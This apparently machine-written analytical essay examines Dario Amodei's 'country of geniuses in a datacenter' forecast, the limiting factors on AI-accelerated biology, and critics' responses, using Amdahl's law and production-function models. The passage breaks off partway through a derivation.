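# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the returns to intelligence it assumes

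## What the 2024 essay says

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a hypothetical AI system that runs as millions of copies at once, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and many times faster than a person. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and formerly worked in biology and neuroscience. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that such a system would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He also argued that research stays slow however clever the researchers are, because experiments take time, data run short, and laws and habits change slowly. Readers have since disagreed about how much those obstacles would limit the speed of progress.

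Amodei wrote the essay to describe what a good outcome from AI might look like, since he and his company mostly talk about its risks. It covers five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He is more confident about new technology than about economic growth, and less confident still about governance. He calls his predictions guesswork, but hopes they are educated enough to get the general picture right even if most of the details turn out wrong.

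### Powerful AI

The usual name for AI that matches or exceeds the human mind across the board is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Amodei finds that term imprecise and too close to science fiction, and writes "powerful AI" instead. He defines it by six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
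2. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new equipment for itself.
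5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow software or the physical world may still hold it back.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks, or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specialising in particular jobs.

He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He leaves open whether psychologists are right to treat it as a single thing. The speed figure describes AI systems that already existed in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but better chips speed them up, and until then the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

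The number of copies surprises people outside the field, who tend to picture a single machine. In an interview about the essay, Amodei said that AI companies already ran thousands or tens of thousands of copies of each model, and that their computing clusters would be large enough to run millions within two or three years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

The fourth property matters most for biology, because a system without a body cannot handle a test tube. Amodei imagines an AI that starts out like a graduate student. It reads the literature, orders the equipment, checks images for contamination, runs the statistics and decides on the next experiment. For the manual work it uses laboratory automation, or hires a human assistant and explains what to do. A leading biologist who once had 50 graduate students would have 1,000. Later, AI systems would lead the laboratories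 and direct the people in them.

The period of 5 to 10 years begins only when a system with these properties exists. In 2024 Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside. If it happened in 2026, his predictions would come true 7 to 12 years after he wrote them, which he describes as an aggressive timeline. He repeated the definition almost word for word in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By his account, the period had still not begun that June, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if the steady gains from added computing power lasted another year or two.

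There may be no identifiable day when AGI begins. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei compared the term "AGI" to "supercomputer" in the 1990s. Computers kept getting faster and eventually did what people had hoped supercomputers would do, such as sequencing the genome, but there was no particular moment when an ordinary computer became a supercomputer.

### Two extremes

Amodei rejects two views of how fast such a system would change the world. One is that everything changes within seconds or days, an event called the Singularity. On this view, a system smarter than humans builds a smarter successor, which builds another, until the series has solved every scientific and engineering problem. In the interview, he caricatured this reasoning as writing down a simple differential equation in which better AI makes AI improve faster, solving it, and concluding that the world will have every possible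 technology five days after the first superhuman model.

He replies that the equation leaves out the physical world. Some steps in the loop require faster hardware, which takes factories a long time to produce. Many biological systems are so complex that running the experiment works better than modelling the result, however intelligent the modeller. Institutions are slow as well. Some commenters on the essay objected that advanced AI could generate enormous amounts of energy, and he answered that more energy would not solve any of these problems. He thinks that even an AI that ignored every government would have trouble overcoming the complexity. An AI that people would want has to obey human laws, and its introduction needs some democratic legitimacy.

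The opposite view is that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little, because real-world data and social habits already limit how fast progress can happen. Amodei says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have seriously raised this concern, though he doubts that either fully believes it. He finds this view as implausible as the Singularity, because he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much sooner, especially if they could direct teams and act in the world as well as analyse it.

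On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he had more sympathy for this second view in some respects. Past gains from computers and the internet disappointed economists, and he cited Robert Solow's remark that the computer revolution was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He still expects change reasonably soon because of a pattern he has seen in large companies and governments. A few people inside understand the technology early and push for it, but they make little progress until a competitor adopts it, as when a bank is alarmed to see a hedge fund using the new tools.

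Cowen replied within days in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress, because he considered human imperfections and existing institutional and legal constraints more binding than Amodei does. As Amodei understands it, Cowen expects the radical change to take 50 or 100 years. Amodei describes his own estimate of 5 or 10 years, rather than 50 or 100 years or a few hours, as "just an instinct".

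### Marginal returns to intelligence

To describe what lies between the extremes, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns to factors of production, such as labour, land and capital. The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the others stay fixed. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 planes and 40 pilots, one more pilot puts one more plane in the air, but if it has 100 of each, another pilot adds almost nothing without another plane.

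Amodei proposes treating intelligence as a factor of production, like labor or capital. For any task, one can then ask how much being smarter helps, and on what timescale. One can also ask which other inputs the task needs, since these become the limiting factors once intelligence is plentiful. The closest research he knows of is on general purpose technologies, such as electricity, and the intangible investments firms must make before such technologies pay off.

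The returns to intelligence vary widely by task. Amodei thinks they are obviously high for inventing technology and for making the decisions behind disease eradication. He also includes the talents of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Milošević government in Serbia. But he doubts that an AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, which is how a central planner could allocate goods without the information that markets gather from millions of separate decisions.

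### The five limiting factors

The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, so experiments on them can't be rushed. Hardware, materials research, communication with people and even existing software also have their own speeds. In science, one experiment often has to finish before anyone can design the next. Ten three-month mouse experiments take two and a half years if each depends on the last, no matter who plans them. A major project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't shorten. The same limit applies to an AI's own learning when it has to learn from the physical world.

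The need for data also limits what intelligence can achieve. Particle physicists are very ingenious and have produced a wide range of theories, but accelerators yield too little data to choose between them. Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Amodei's third factor is intrinsic complexity, and his example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity. The system is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by about ten days, and one a million times more precise extends it by about twenty. Even enormous improvements in measurement or computing therefore extend the forecast only slightly. Amodei expects economies to behave similarly.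 On the Lex Fridman Podcast he guessed that if humans can forecast the economy one quarter ahead, which he was not sure they can, an AI "a zillion times smarter" might forecast it a year ahead.

Constraints from humans come fourth. An AI that shares human values would not break laws, hurt people or damage society to get a result. It would have to work within legal requirements for clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the way governments behave, even where these are inefficient or harmful. He gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as examples of inventions that work well technically but have achieved much less than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear.

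The last factor is physical laws, which he describes as a starker version of the first. Nothing travels faster than light. Some processes, such as stirring a pudding, cannot be reversed. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information always takes some minimum amount of energy, which limits how much computing can go on in a given space.

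Amodei sees the main obstacles in biology as slow experiments, a shortage of useful data, and the complexity of living systems, and he regards the three as connected. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. Data are plentiful, but few of them isolate one biological effect from the thousands of other processes in a cell, partly because the system is so complex. Human constraints become an obstacle later, during clinical trials.

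### Short run and long run

In Amodei's account, all five limiting factors severely restrict powerful AI at first, but over time it finds more and more ways around most of them. For example, if scientists can study a process only in live animals, even a cleverer scientist has to wait for the animals, but with more time that scientist might invent a way to study the process in cell cultures. AI can also help build the bigger accelerator that supplies the missing data, improve the clinical trial system, create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or advance the science until human trials are cheaper and less necessary. The limits never disappear completely, and the physical laws cannot be changed at all.

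On the Lex Fridman Podcast he gave the example of a trial that once needed 5,000 people, and $100 million and a year to enrol them. With better statistical design, it might need 500 people and two months. Researchers could also move some work from human trials to animals, and some from animals to computer simulation, though he added that AI would not be able to simulate everything.

The same reasoning explains why Amodei gives so little space to AI that improves AI. In a footnote he says this will probably happen, and that AI will go on getting smarter quickly. He expects the effect on the rest of science to be smaller than people imagine, because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. A laboratory that is already waiting for its mice to grow gains little from a smarter AI. He concludes that factors other than intelligence matter most for the pace of progress outside AI.

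### The compressed 21st century

After weighing these limits, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up the discoveries that drive biology at least tenfold, mainly because a small number of new tools and techniques account for much of the field's progress. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century", in which, within a few years of powerful AI, biology and medicine make all the progress they would otherwise have made by 2100. To make specific predictions, he asks what human scientists would achieve unaided in the next hundred years. Each prediction therefore depends on his judgement of what they would achieve and of how much AI would speed it up. He admits that he used no rigorous method and that his list of predictions is almost certainly wrong in its details.

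He predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections. Fast-evolving germs, such as the drug-resistant strains that breed in hospitals, might be exceptions. Whether a disease disappears everywhere or only from some countries depends on poverty and inequality.

He expects most cancer to be eliminated. Death rates from cancer had been falling by about 2% a year for several decades, and CAR-T therapy, which re-engineers a patient's own immune cells, had already largely cured some leukaemias. He writes that reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible". He thinks cancer is probably the hardest of these diseases to eliminate completely, because it is varied and adaptable, and would not be surprised if some rare and difficult types persisted.

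Better embryo screening would probably prevent most cases of genetic disease, and a safer, more reliable descendant of the gene-editing tool CRISPR may cure most people who already have such a disease. Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells could take the longest to cure.

Researchers have struggled with Alzheimer's disease because nobody has worked out exactly what causes it. Amodei thinks better measuring tools are the right way to solve this problem, and sees "a good chance" of eventually preventing the disease with fairly simple treatments. He is less optimistic about people who already have it, since the damage may be very difficult to reverse. Diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disorders mostly look easier to him than cancer or Alzheimer's. He also foresees what he calls biological freedom, in which people control their own weight, appearance and reproduction.

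The boldest prediction is a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. Amodei concedes that the earlier gain came largely from preventing deaths in childhood and that slowing ageing would need different treatments. He notes that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He guesses that the greatest need is for reliable biological markers of ageing, so that researchers can test a treatment without waiting decades for the result. Even if scientists succeeded within the 5 to 10 years, they might not know it, because no study would have run long enough. Beyond 150, he mentions "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds years faster than people use them up, but says there is no guarantee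 that biology allows it.

He applies the same tenfold speed to neuroscience and predicts that most mental illness "can probably be cured", including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. He expects progress to come from new drugs and genetics, finer measurement and control of neurons, theories of the brain that draw on what engineers have learned about artificial networks, and behavioural therapy. He cautions that he is not an expert in psychiatry, and that his work in neuroscience was building probes to record from small groups of neurons. He is "very uncertain" about conditions that involve the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, which may be harder to treat.

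Amodei thinks embryo screening could probably prevent most mental illness too, though many genes contribute to each disorder, and parents might unknowingly select against good traits linked to the risk. He also expects medicine to solve milder problems such as poor concentration or a quick temper. He thinks uploading a human mind to a computer is almost certainly possible in principle, but likely to take longer than the 5 to 10 years the essay covers.

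All of these predictions are about what medicine will be able to do, and Amodei treats its spread to poor countries separately. He considers 5 to 10 years a reasonable time for perhaps half of the health benefits to reach even the poorest countries, if governments and charities make a huge effort. He calls economic growth of 20% a year across the developing world "a dream scenario" and says it would not happen by default.

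## Whether the essay's limits and its predictions agree

Amodei argues that many experiments cannot be hurried and that biology could still move ten times faster. Both can be true, because waiting for cells and animals to grow is only part of what takes time in research. A tenfold speedup is possible if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than a tenth of the time research now takes. Amodei does not estimate that share. He bases the tenfold figure instead on an argument about a small number of very important discoveries.

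### The argument in steps

Amodei does not number his premises, but they amount to these:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. With many more talented researchers, the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more.
3. Many of the discoveries, "perhaps most", do not depend on one another, so researchers can work on them at the same time.
4. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.
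5. Powerful AI would do the work of those extra researchers, and would therefore deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

The discoveries he has in mind are mostly tools. His examples include the gene editor CRISPR, advanced microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining a light on it. A few are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. He thinks these discoveries matter so much because they get around two of the limits he lists, complexity and poor data. A biologist who can change one gene at a time no longer has to guess its effect from thousands of things happening at once.

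He supports the second premise with three claims about history, and his argument needs all three to be true. The first is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. The second is that many discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but they took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. The third is that successful projects were often small efforts that few people thought promising.

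Ten major discoveries a year would add up to 50 to 100 over 5 to 10 years. That fits Amodei's suggestion that readers imagine what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would achieve. He also believes that scientists who were better at making connections could make hundreds of such discoveries, so they would not run out in that time.

Some critics reject the premise that AI will become this capable. In Programmable Mutter's *The engineer as magus*, the political scientist Henry Farrell mentions an argument by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang that bottlenecks would remain however good the AI was. Farrell's own objection is that larger language models will not become truly intelligent. If Farrell is right, the country of geniuses will never exist, but his objection has no bearing on how fast such a country would cure diseases if it did.

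### From faster discovery to faster progress

Amodei takes the arithmetic no further than the tenfold figure. The calculations from here on use his numbers but are not his.

"50 to 100 years in 5 to 10" implies a speedup of anywhere from fivefold (50 years of progress in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5). Amodei also describes the prediction as all the progress of the 21st century. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026, 74 years of the century would remain, and fitting their progress into 5 to 10 years would take a speedup of between 7 and 15 times.

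Suppose that major discoveries drive half of progress and that ordinary research, which AI does not speed up, drives the other half. If the two halves add together, each normally contributes half a year of progress per year. If AI makes the discoveries ten times faster, they contribute five years of progress per year while ordinary research still contributes half a year, so the total is 5.5 times the old rate. At that rate, 50 years of progress takes about nine years, which is just inside the window, but 100 years of progress takes about 18.

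The gain is much smaller if the ordinary research has to come after the discovery, as when laboratories must refine a new tool before anyone can make a medicine with it. Suppose a project used to need five years for the discovery and five for the follow-up. If the discovery now takes six months and the follow-up still takes five years, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast. Even an instant discovery would make it only twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job that cannot be accelerated limits the speedup of the whole.

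Amodei says "more than" half, so discoveries could account for a larger share of the work. At 80%, the two totals rise to 8.2 and 3.6. But if the follow-up has to come after the discoveries, even a fivefold speedup requires discoveries to make up about 89% of the work.

The tenfold figure therefore relies heavily on the fourth premise, that the rest "mostly follows". This could mean that other progress depends on the discoveries, or that it happens as quickly as they do. Only the second meaning gives a tenfold speedup, but the essay's account of CRISPR supports the first. Researchers have had to make the original technique more accurate, better at reaching particular cells, and less likely to edit the wrong gene. Amodei says safe use in people requires all of these improvements.

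His best answer is that AI would do the follow-up work too, since he expects it to take on nearly everything biologists do. In the example of the ten-year project, the whole project goes five times faster if the follow-up goes 3.3 times faster, and ten times faster only if the follow-up also goes ten times faster.

A whole field also differs from a single project, because laboratories can follow up one discovery while they search for the next. Suppose the follow-up takes five years, but laboratories can handle ten times as many projects at once. New medicines would then appear ten times as often, starting after five years. The second five years of a decade would produce as many medicines as 50 years at the old rate, while the first five would produce only those already on the way.

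### A thousand years in ten, but not a hundred in one

The same distinction between delay and rate explains two opinions in the essay that look odd together. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Yet he is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. That would be a 200-fold speedup over five years, or a 100-fold speedup over ten, which is the same rate he doubts for a single year.

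Amodei reconciles his two opinions by proposing "an unavoidable constant delay", with a great deal of parallel work on top. For example, suppose that the first two years produce no progress, because experiments are running and factories are building equipment, and that every later year produces 125 years of progress. The total is then zero after one year and 1,000 years of progress after ten, so on these assumptions he can hold both opinions.

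If progress depends on long chains of experiments, each of which needs the result of the one before, he cannot reject 100 years of progress in one year without also rejecting 1,000 years in ten. Suppose that 1,000 years of progress requires a chain ten times as long as 100 years does. If the chain for 100 years takes more than one year, the chain for 1,000 years takes more than ten, however long each experiment lasts.

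In an intermediate case, the chain grows with the square root of progress, so 1,000 years of progress takes about 3.2 times as long as 100. Both opinions could then be right if the minimum time for a century of progress is between one and three years. But at one major discovery a year, 1,000 years of progress means 1,000 discoveries, and Amodei thinks hundreds could be made now. The rest would presumably depend on earlier ones, which would make the chain longer.

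The main prediction requires less. The longest chain of dependent discoveries in a century of biology has to fit into 5 to 10 years, which is enough time for 20 to 40 three-month mouse experiments in a row, or 5 to 10 one-year trials. We can't tell from the third premise whether it fits, because that depends more on the length of the chain than on the number of independent discoveries. Suppose 90 of 100 discoveries are independent and the other ten must come in order, one a year. Researchers might finish the 90 early and still need ten years for the rest. Most of the progress would arrive on time, unless the most valuable medicines depend on the last discovery in the chain.

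Discoveries that do not depend on one another may still depend on the same missing knowledge. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to the essay, the biology writer Niko McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks he passes too quickly over the tools that laboratories need first. McCarty argues that inventions such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines come from a deeper understanding of cells, which comes from slow experiments. For example, nobody can be sure whether the bacterium E. coli will make a working protein from a gene of the small plant Arabidopsis until someone tries it. Copying DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

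Amodei cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a proof of principle because it did much better than decades of careful physics modelling. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) points out that AlphaFold learned from a huge public collection of protein structures that biologists had already measured. No such collection exists for cancer, and much of the data would have to come from living bodies as they age. If many discoveries depend on data like these, working on all of them at once does not make the data available sooner.

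McCarty suggests ways to speed up the experiments. One is to replace E. coli, which divides every 20 minutes at best, with a bacterium from a Georgia salt marsh that divides every 9.4 minutes. Cheaper DNA would also help, but the price of making one letter stopped falling around 2020, after dropping from about $20 in 2000 to about 10 cents. These ideas support Amodei's belief that people can work around physical limits, though the gains are modest. Bacteria that grow twice as fast, for example, would save a day or two per experiment.

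It is harder to say how much laboratory time is unavoidable waiting. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse and whose laboratory once spent six months on a failing project because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. Rodriques tells the story to explain why robots will not soon replace people at the bench, since a robot would have to notice an oily film that should not be there. But no biological process required those six months, and a more observant researcher might have saved most of them. A tenfold speedup would have to remove delays of this kind.

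### One year per drug

Clinical trials are the last step in developing almost every medicine. Amodei assumes that a drug takes about one year from start to finish and that finding one that works takes "a few tries". His precedent is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and which he thinks they arguably should have approved in about two. He says most trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and qualifies for faster approval.

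If "a few" means three to five trials of about a year each, and each depends on the last, the trials take three to five years. That leaves five to seven years of a ten-year window for everything before the trials, but at most two years of a five-year window, and possibly none. The five-year prediction works only if AI finds good candidates almost immediately or each trial takes much less than a year.

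One-year trials also suit some of his predictions better than others, because some benefits show up sooner. The judgements in the table assume, as he does, that the treatments work very well.

| Prediction | What a trial would have to show | Does it fit at about a year per try? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and treatment of infections | Fewer people catch the disease, or more recover | Yes, if the infection is common enough |
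| Cures for cancer | Tumours disappear and do not return | Partly, since lasting remission takes years to confirm |
| Cures for genetic disease | The corrected gene relieves the symptoms | Yes, if symptoms respond quickly |
| Treatment of obesity and diabetes | Weight or blood sugar falls and stays down | Yes |
| Cures for most mental illness | Symptoms go away and stay away | Mostly, though relapses take longer to rule out |
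| Prevention of Alzheimer's | Healthy people do not develop it later | Only if an early sign can stand in for the disease |
| Doubling of the human lifespan | People live to about 150 | No |

The essay's limits and predictions disagree most clearly on lifespan. A person who is 75 when powerful AI arrives would be 85 at most when the predicted period ends, so nobody could have seen a treatment extend people's lives to 150 by then. Amodei accepts in a footnote that scientists might succeed without knowing it. The prediction could therefore still be true, but regulators would have to approve the treatment without direct evidence of its main benefit.

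Amodei hopes that biological markers of ageing will provide indirect evidence much sooner. An article in Transformer describes this as circular. AI could help show which markers predict a longer life, but it would have to learn this from human trials, which for now take as long as they always have. Records from past studies might shorten the process, but a marker that predicts natural lifespan may not respond in the same way to a new drug.

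Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, disputes the one-year figure itself. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), she argues that the figure is based on confusing a drug's chance of success with the time needed to prove that success. A better drug is more likely to succeed, but doctors still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the result. Her example is the bone disease osteoporosis, for which an unusually good rat model helps companies choose drugs that work. About 84% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases, but they still take years because researchers have to wait for enough people to break a bone.

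Teslo attributes the one-year figure to a 2026 interview with Amodei. In the transcript, the interviewer makes that assumption, but Teslo's criticism still applies to Amodei, who had used nearly the same figure in his essay. The criticism does not refute his point about large effects, which can shorten a trial when the benefit appears soon. In osteoporosis, however, if fractures are rare, even a drug that prevented all of them would need a long or very large trial to prove it.

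A reader replying to Teslo's article at Asimov Press defended Amodei with a more extreme case. Suppose an AI designs a drug for a chronic disease, and a few months later every patient is healthy by every available measure. Regulators would probably not need 15 more years of study. This is a good answer for diseases that people already have, but it doesn't help with prevention, because people in a prevention trial start out healthy, and their good health a few months later proves very little. Much of Amodei's list involves prevention, including preventing Alzheimer's and most new cases of cancer.

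Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline. He was describing the present system, whereas the one-year figure is for excellent drugs under favourable conditions. But at seven or eight years each, one try would take up most of a ten-year window, and three in a row would take more than 20 years. The prediction can come true only if the favourable conditions become normal almost as soon as powerful AI arrives.

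### Discovery, treatment and elimination

"Curing cancer" can mean discovering how to stop the disease, having a tested treatment that works, or largely eliminating the disease from the population. Each takes longer than the one before. The tenfold figure applies to discovery and the one-year trial applies to testing, but several of the essay's predictions are about largely eliminating the disease.

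Amodei distinguishes developing a cure from eradicating the disease from the world. He also argues that medicine has an unusually good record of adoption, since people generally use a drug once it exists, even though developing it is cumbersome.

The cancer prediction nevertheless moves from the second achievement to the third. A 95% fall in deaths and new cases across a whole population requires people to receive the treatments as well as scientists to invent them. New cases fall that far only if nearly everyone at risk takes something that prevents the disease or avoids whatever causes it.

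The 95% figure is also higher than his own trend supports. He takes the 2% yearly fall in death rates as a sign that human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. A fall of 2% a year removes about 64% of deaths over 50 years and 87% over 100, and takes about 148 years to reach 95%. So the prediction exceeds what 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress would achieve, unless human researchers would have sped up without AI. The prediction also covers new cases as well as deaths, while the trend covers only deaths.

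Amodei separated the stages more clearly when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said that after AI makes a biological discovery, companies have to manufacture the drug and regulators have to approve it, and then it has to reach everyone. The COVID vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone, about twice as long as it had taken to win approval. The polio vaccine is more than half a century old, and health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the most remote places. Amodei called polio the hardest case and expects most treatments to spread faster.

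The essay is less clear about when the time for distribution starts. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI's arrival. But a treatment that doctors first use in the eighth year would have only two years to spread. If each treatment needs its own 5 to 10 years, half of the benefits would reach those countries 10 to 20 years after powerful AI arrives.

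By 2026, Amodei himself was complaining about the slogan that AI will cure cancer. In a post quoted by Transformer, he said that most people found it deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would work instead. He added that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

### Whether the limits give way in time

The essay's most serious conflict is over timing. Amodei expects the limits to loosen gradually, but his 5 to 10 years begin immediately, and he does not say how much of that time the slow early period takes up. The ways around the limits also take time. For example, before cell cultures can replace live animals, researchers have to compare the two, and the animals still grow at their usual speed. If loosening the limits took five years and little else happened meanwhile, the five-year version of the prediction would fail. The ten-year version would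 require all the progress to happen in the last five years, at 10 to 20 times the normal rate.

In Amodei's defence, a limit on experiment speed sets the shortest time for one project, while the prediction concerns how many projects finish within the window. If a medicine takes four years from idea to approval, AI could meet the prediction without shortening that time by running many more projects at once and starting them early. Amodei also expects AI to reduce the number of tries needed by choosing better experiments, learning more from the first round, and building animal and cell models that better predict what will happen in people.

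This defence answers the charge of contradiction, but it holds only if laboratories, trial sites and regulators can handle many more projects at once. Amodei told Patel that AI would speed up drug discovery so much that the approval pipeline would jam. In his policy essay that June, he asked regulators to prepare for computer simulations that could replace some slow tests, and to create more flexible routes to fast approval. His concern about approval brings him closer to Tyler Cowen, who had put more weight on legal and institutional limits from the start.

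## Mathematical models of bottlenecks in research

Better thinking may reduce the number of experiments a research project needs. Mathematical models can include this effect, which simple arithmetic leaves out, but they can't establish how much of research is unavoidable waiting. Economists and AI researchers have reached very different conclusions from almost the same equations, mostly because they disagree about how far thinking can replace other inputs.

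### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing. The engineer Gene Amdahl set out the idea in 1967, and programmers use it to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors at once. The derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose a piece of work takes one year, and AI can make a share *p* of it *s* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *p* years, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s* years. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

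speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*). If AI accelerates 90% of the work without limit, a year's work still takes a tenth of a year, so the speedup is 10.

The table gives the share of the work that AI would have to accelerate to meet Amodei's prediction. It covers the lowest and highest AI speeds in his range, as well as unlimited speed, which no real system has.

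| Overall speedup | AI part 10 times faster | AI part 100 times faster | AI part infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | Impossible | 96% | 95% |

Beyond a certain point, making the AI faster hardly matters. If it can accelerate 90% of the work, speeding up that share 100-fold instead of 10-fold raises the overall speedup from 5.3 to 9.2 times, but a 1,000-fold speedup raises it only to 9.9. The country of geniuses would therefore speed up research much more by taking over another few per cent of the work than by running faster.

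Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a process takes the same time however fast the rest becomes. This may be too strict for research. If a better experimental design cuts waiting from 10% of the original time to 5%, the maximum speedup doubles from 10 times to 20 times.

### The novelty bottleneck

One attempt to apply Amdahl's law to the country of geniuses puts the bottleneck in human judgement. Jacky Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, imagines a person who gives an AI agent a task made of many small decisions. Some are routine, and the agent can guess what the person wants. The others are novel, and the person has to explain. The person also checks the output, corrects mistakes and divides the task into pieces. Liang makes five assumptions:

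1. The decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a small, fixed amount of instruction.
2. Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant.
3. Checking takes effort in proportion to the amount of output.
4. The person supplies the goals, and the agent carries them out.
5. The agent does not learn during the task.

Human effort therefore stays proportional to the size of the task. If explaining, checking, correcting and dividing each take an average effort per decision, the total effort is the number of decisions times the sum of the four averages. A better agent lowers the averages, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. Effort stops growing with the task only if all four averages reach zero, which means the agent needs no help beyond the original request.

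Liang admits that this result is "essentially bookkeeping", because the assumptions already imply it. For the same reason, simulations of tasks with 10 to 5,000 decisions gave the same proportional growth. When 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable agent that could correct itself cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. Liang thinks the fifth assumption is the most likely to fail. If an agent learned fast enough during a task, human effort would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size.

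Liang argues that Amodei's timeline is years rather than months because adding more agents cannot speed up novel insight, where each breakthrough depends on the one before. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is this chain of insights, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to about tenfold, "yielding exactly the 5–10 year timeline".

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Liang does not measure the 10% share. The model would fit a fivefold speedup equally well with a share of 20%, or a century of progress in a single year with a share of 1%. A tenfold overall speedup also requires infinite speed on the routine work, but Liang describes only a tenfold gain there as plausible. With that gain, the overall speedup is 5.3, so 50 years of progress would take about nine and a half years and a century would take 19.

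The explanation also relies on humans to supply the novelty, whereas Amodei's geniuses would have the insights themselves. Liang excludes AI that pursues its own goals from the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of consecutive insights in a few days. At that speed, a chain of insights that used to take ten years would take five weeks, so such chains can't be the reason the compression takes years.

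Slow experiments could be a bottleneck, but Liang leaves them out of the model. Liang lists laboratory experiments and clinical trials among the things AI cannot shorten, but counts running assays (laboratory tests) as part of the routine 90% that AI can accelerate. This choice determines the result for biology, because the share AI cannot accelerate could be far more than 10% if it includes assays and animal studies.

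### Thinking and experiments as two inputs

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation that gives the output for any combination of inputs. With thinking *T* and experiments *X*, a common form is:

progress = (*p*·*T*^*r* + (1 − *p*)·*X*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Both inputs start at 1, so progress also starts at 1. Here *p* is thinking's initial share of the cost of research, and *r* determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert *r* into the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − *r*). If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thinking, researchers who want the most progress for their money raise the ratio of thinking to experiments by about σ%.

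When the elasticity is zero, neither input can replace the other, and progress depends only on whichever is scarcer, as in Amodei's example of planes and pilots.

Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is one half. Then *r* is −1, and the equation becomes:

progress = 1 / (*p*/*T* + (1 − *p*)/*X*)

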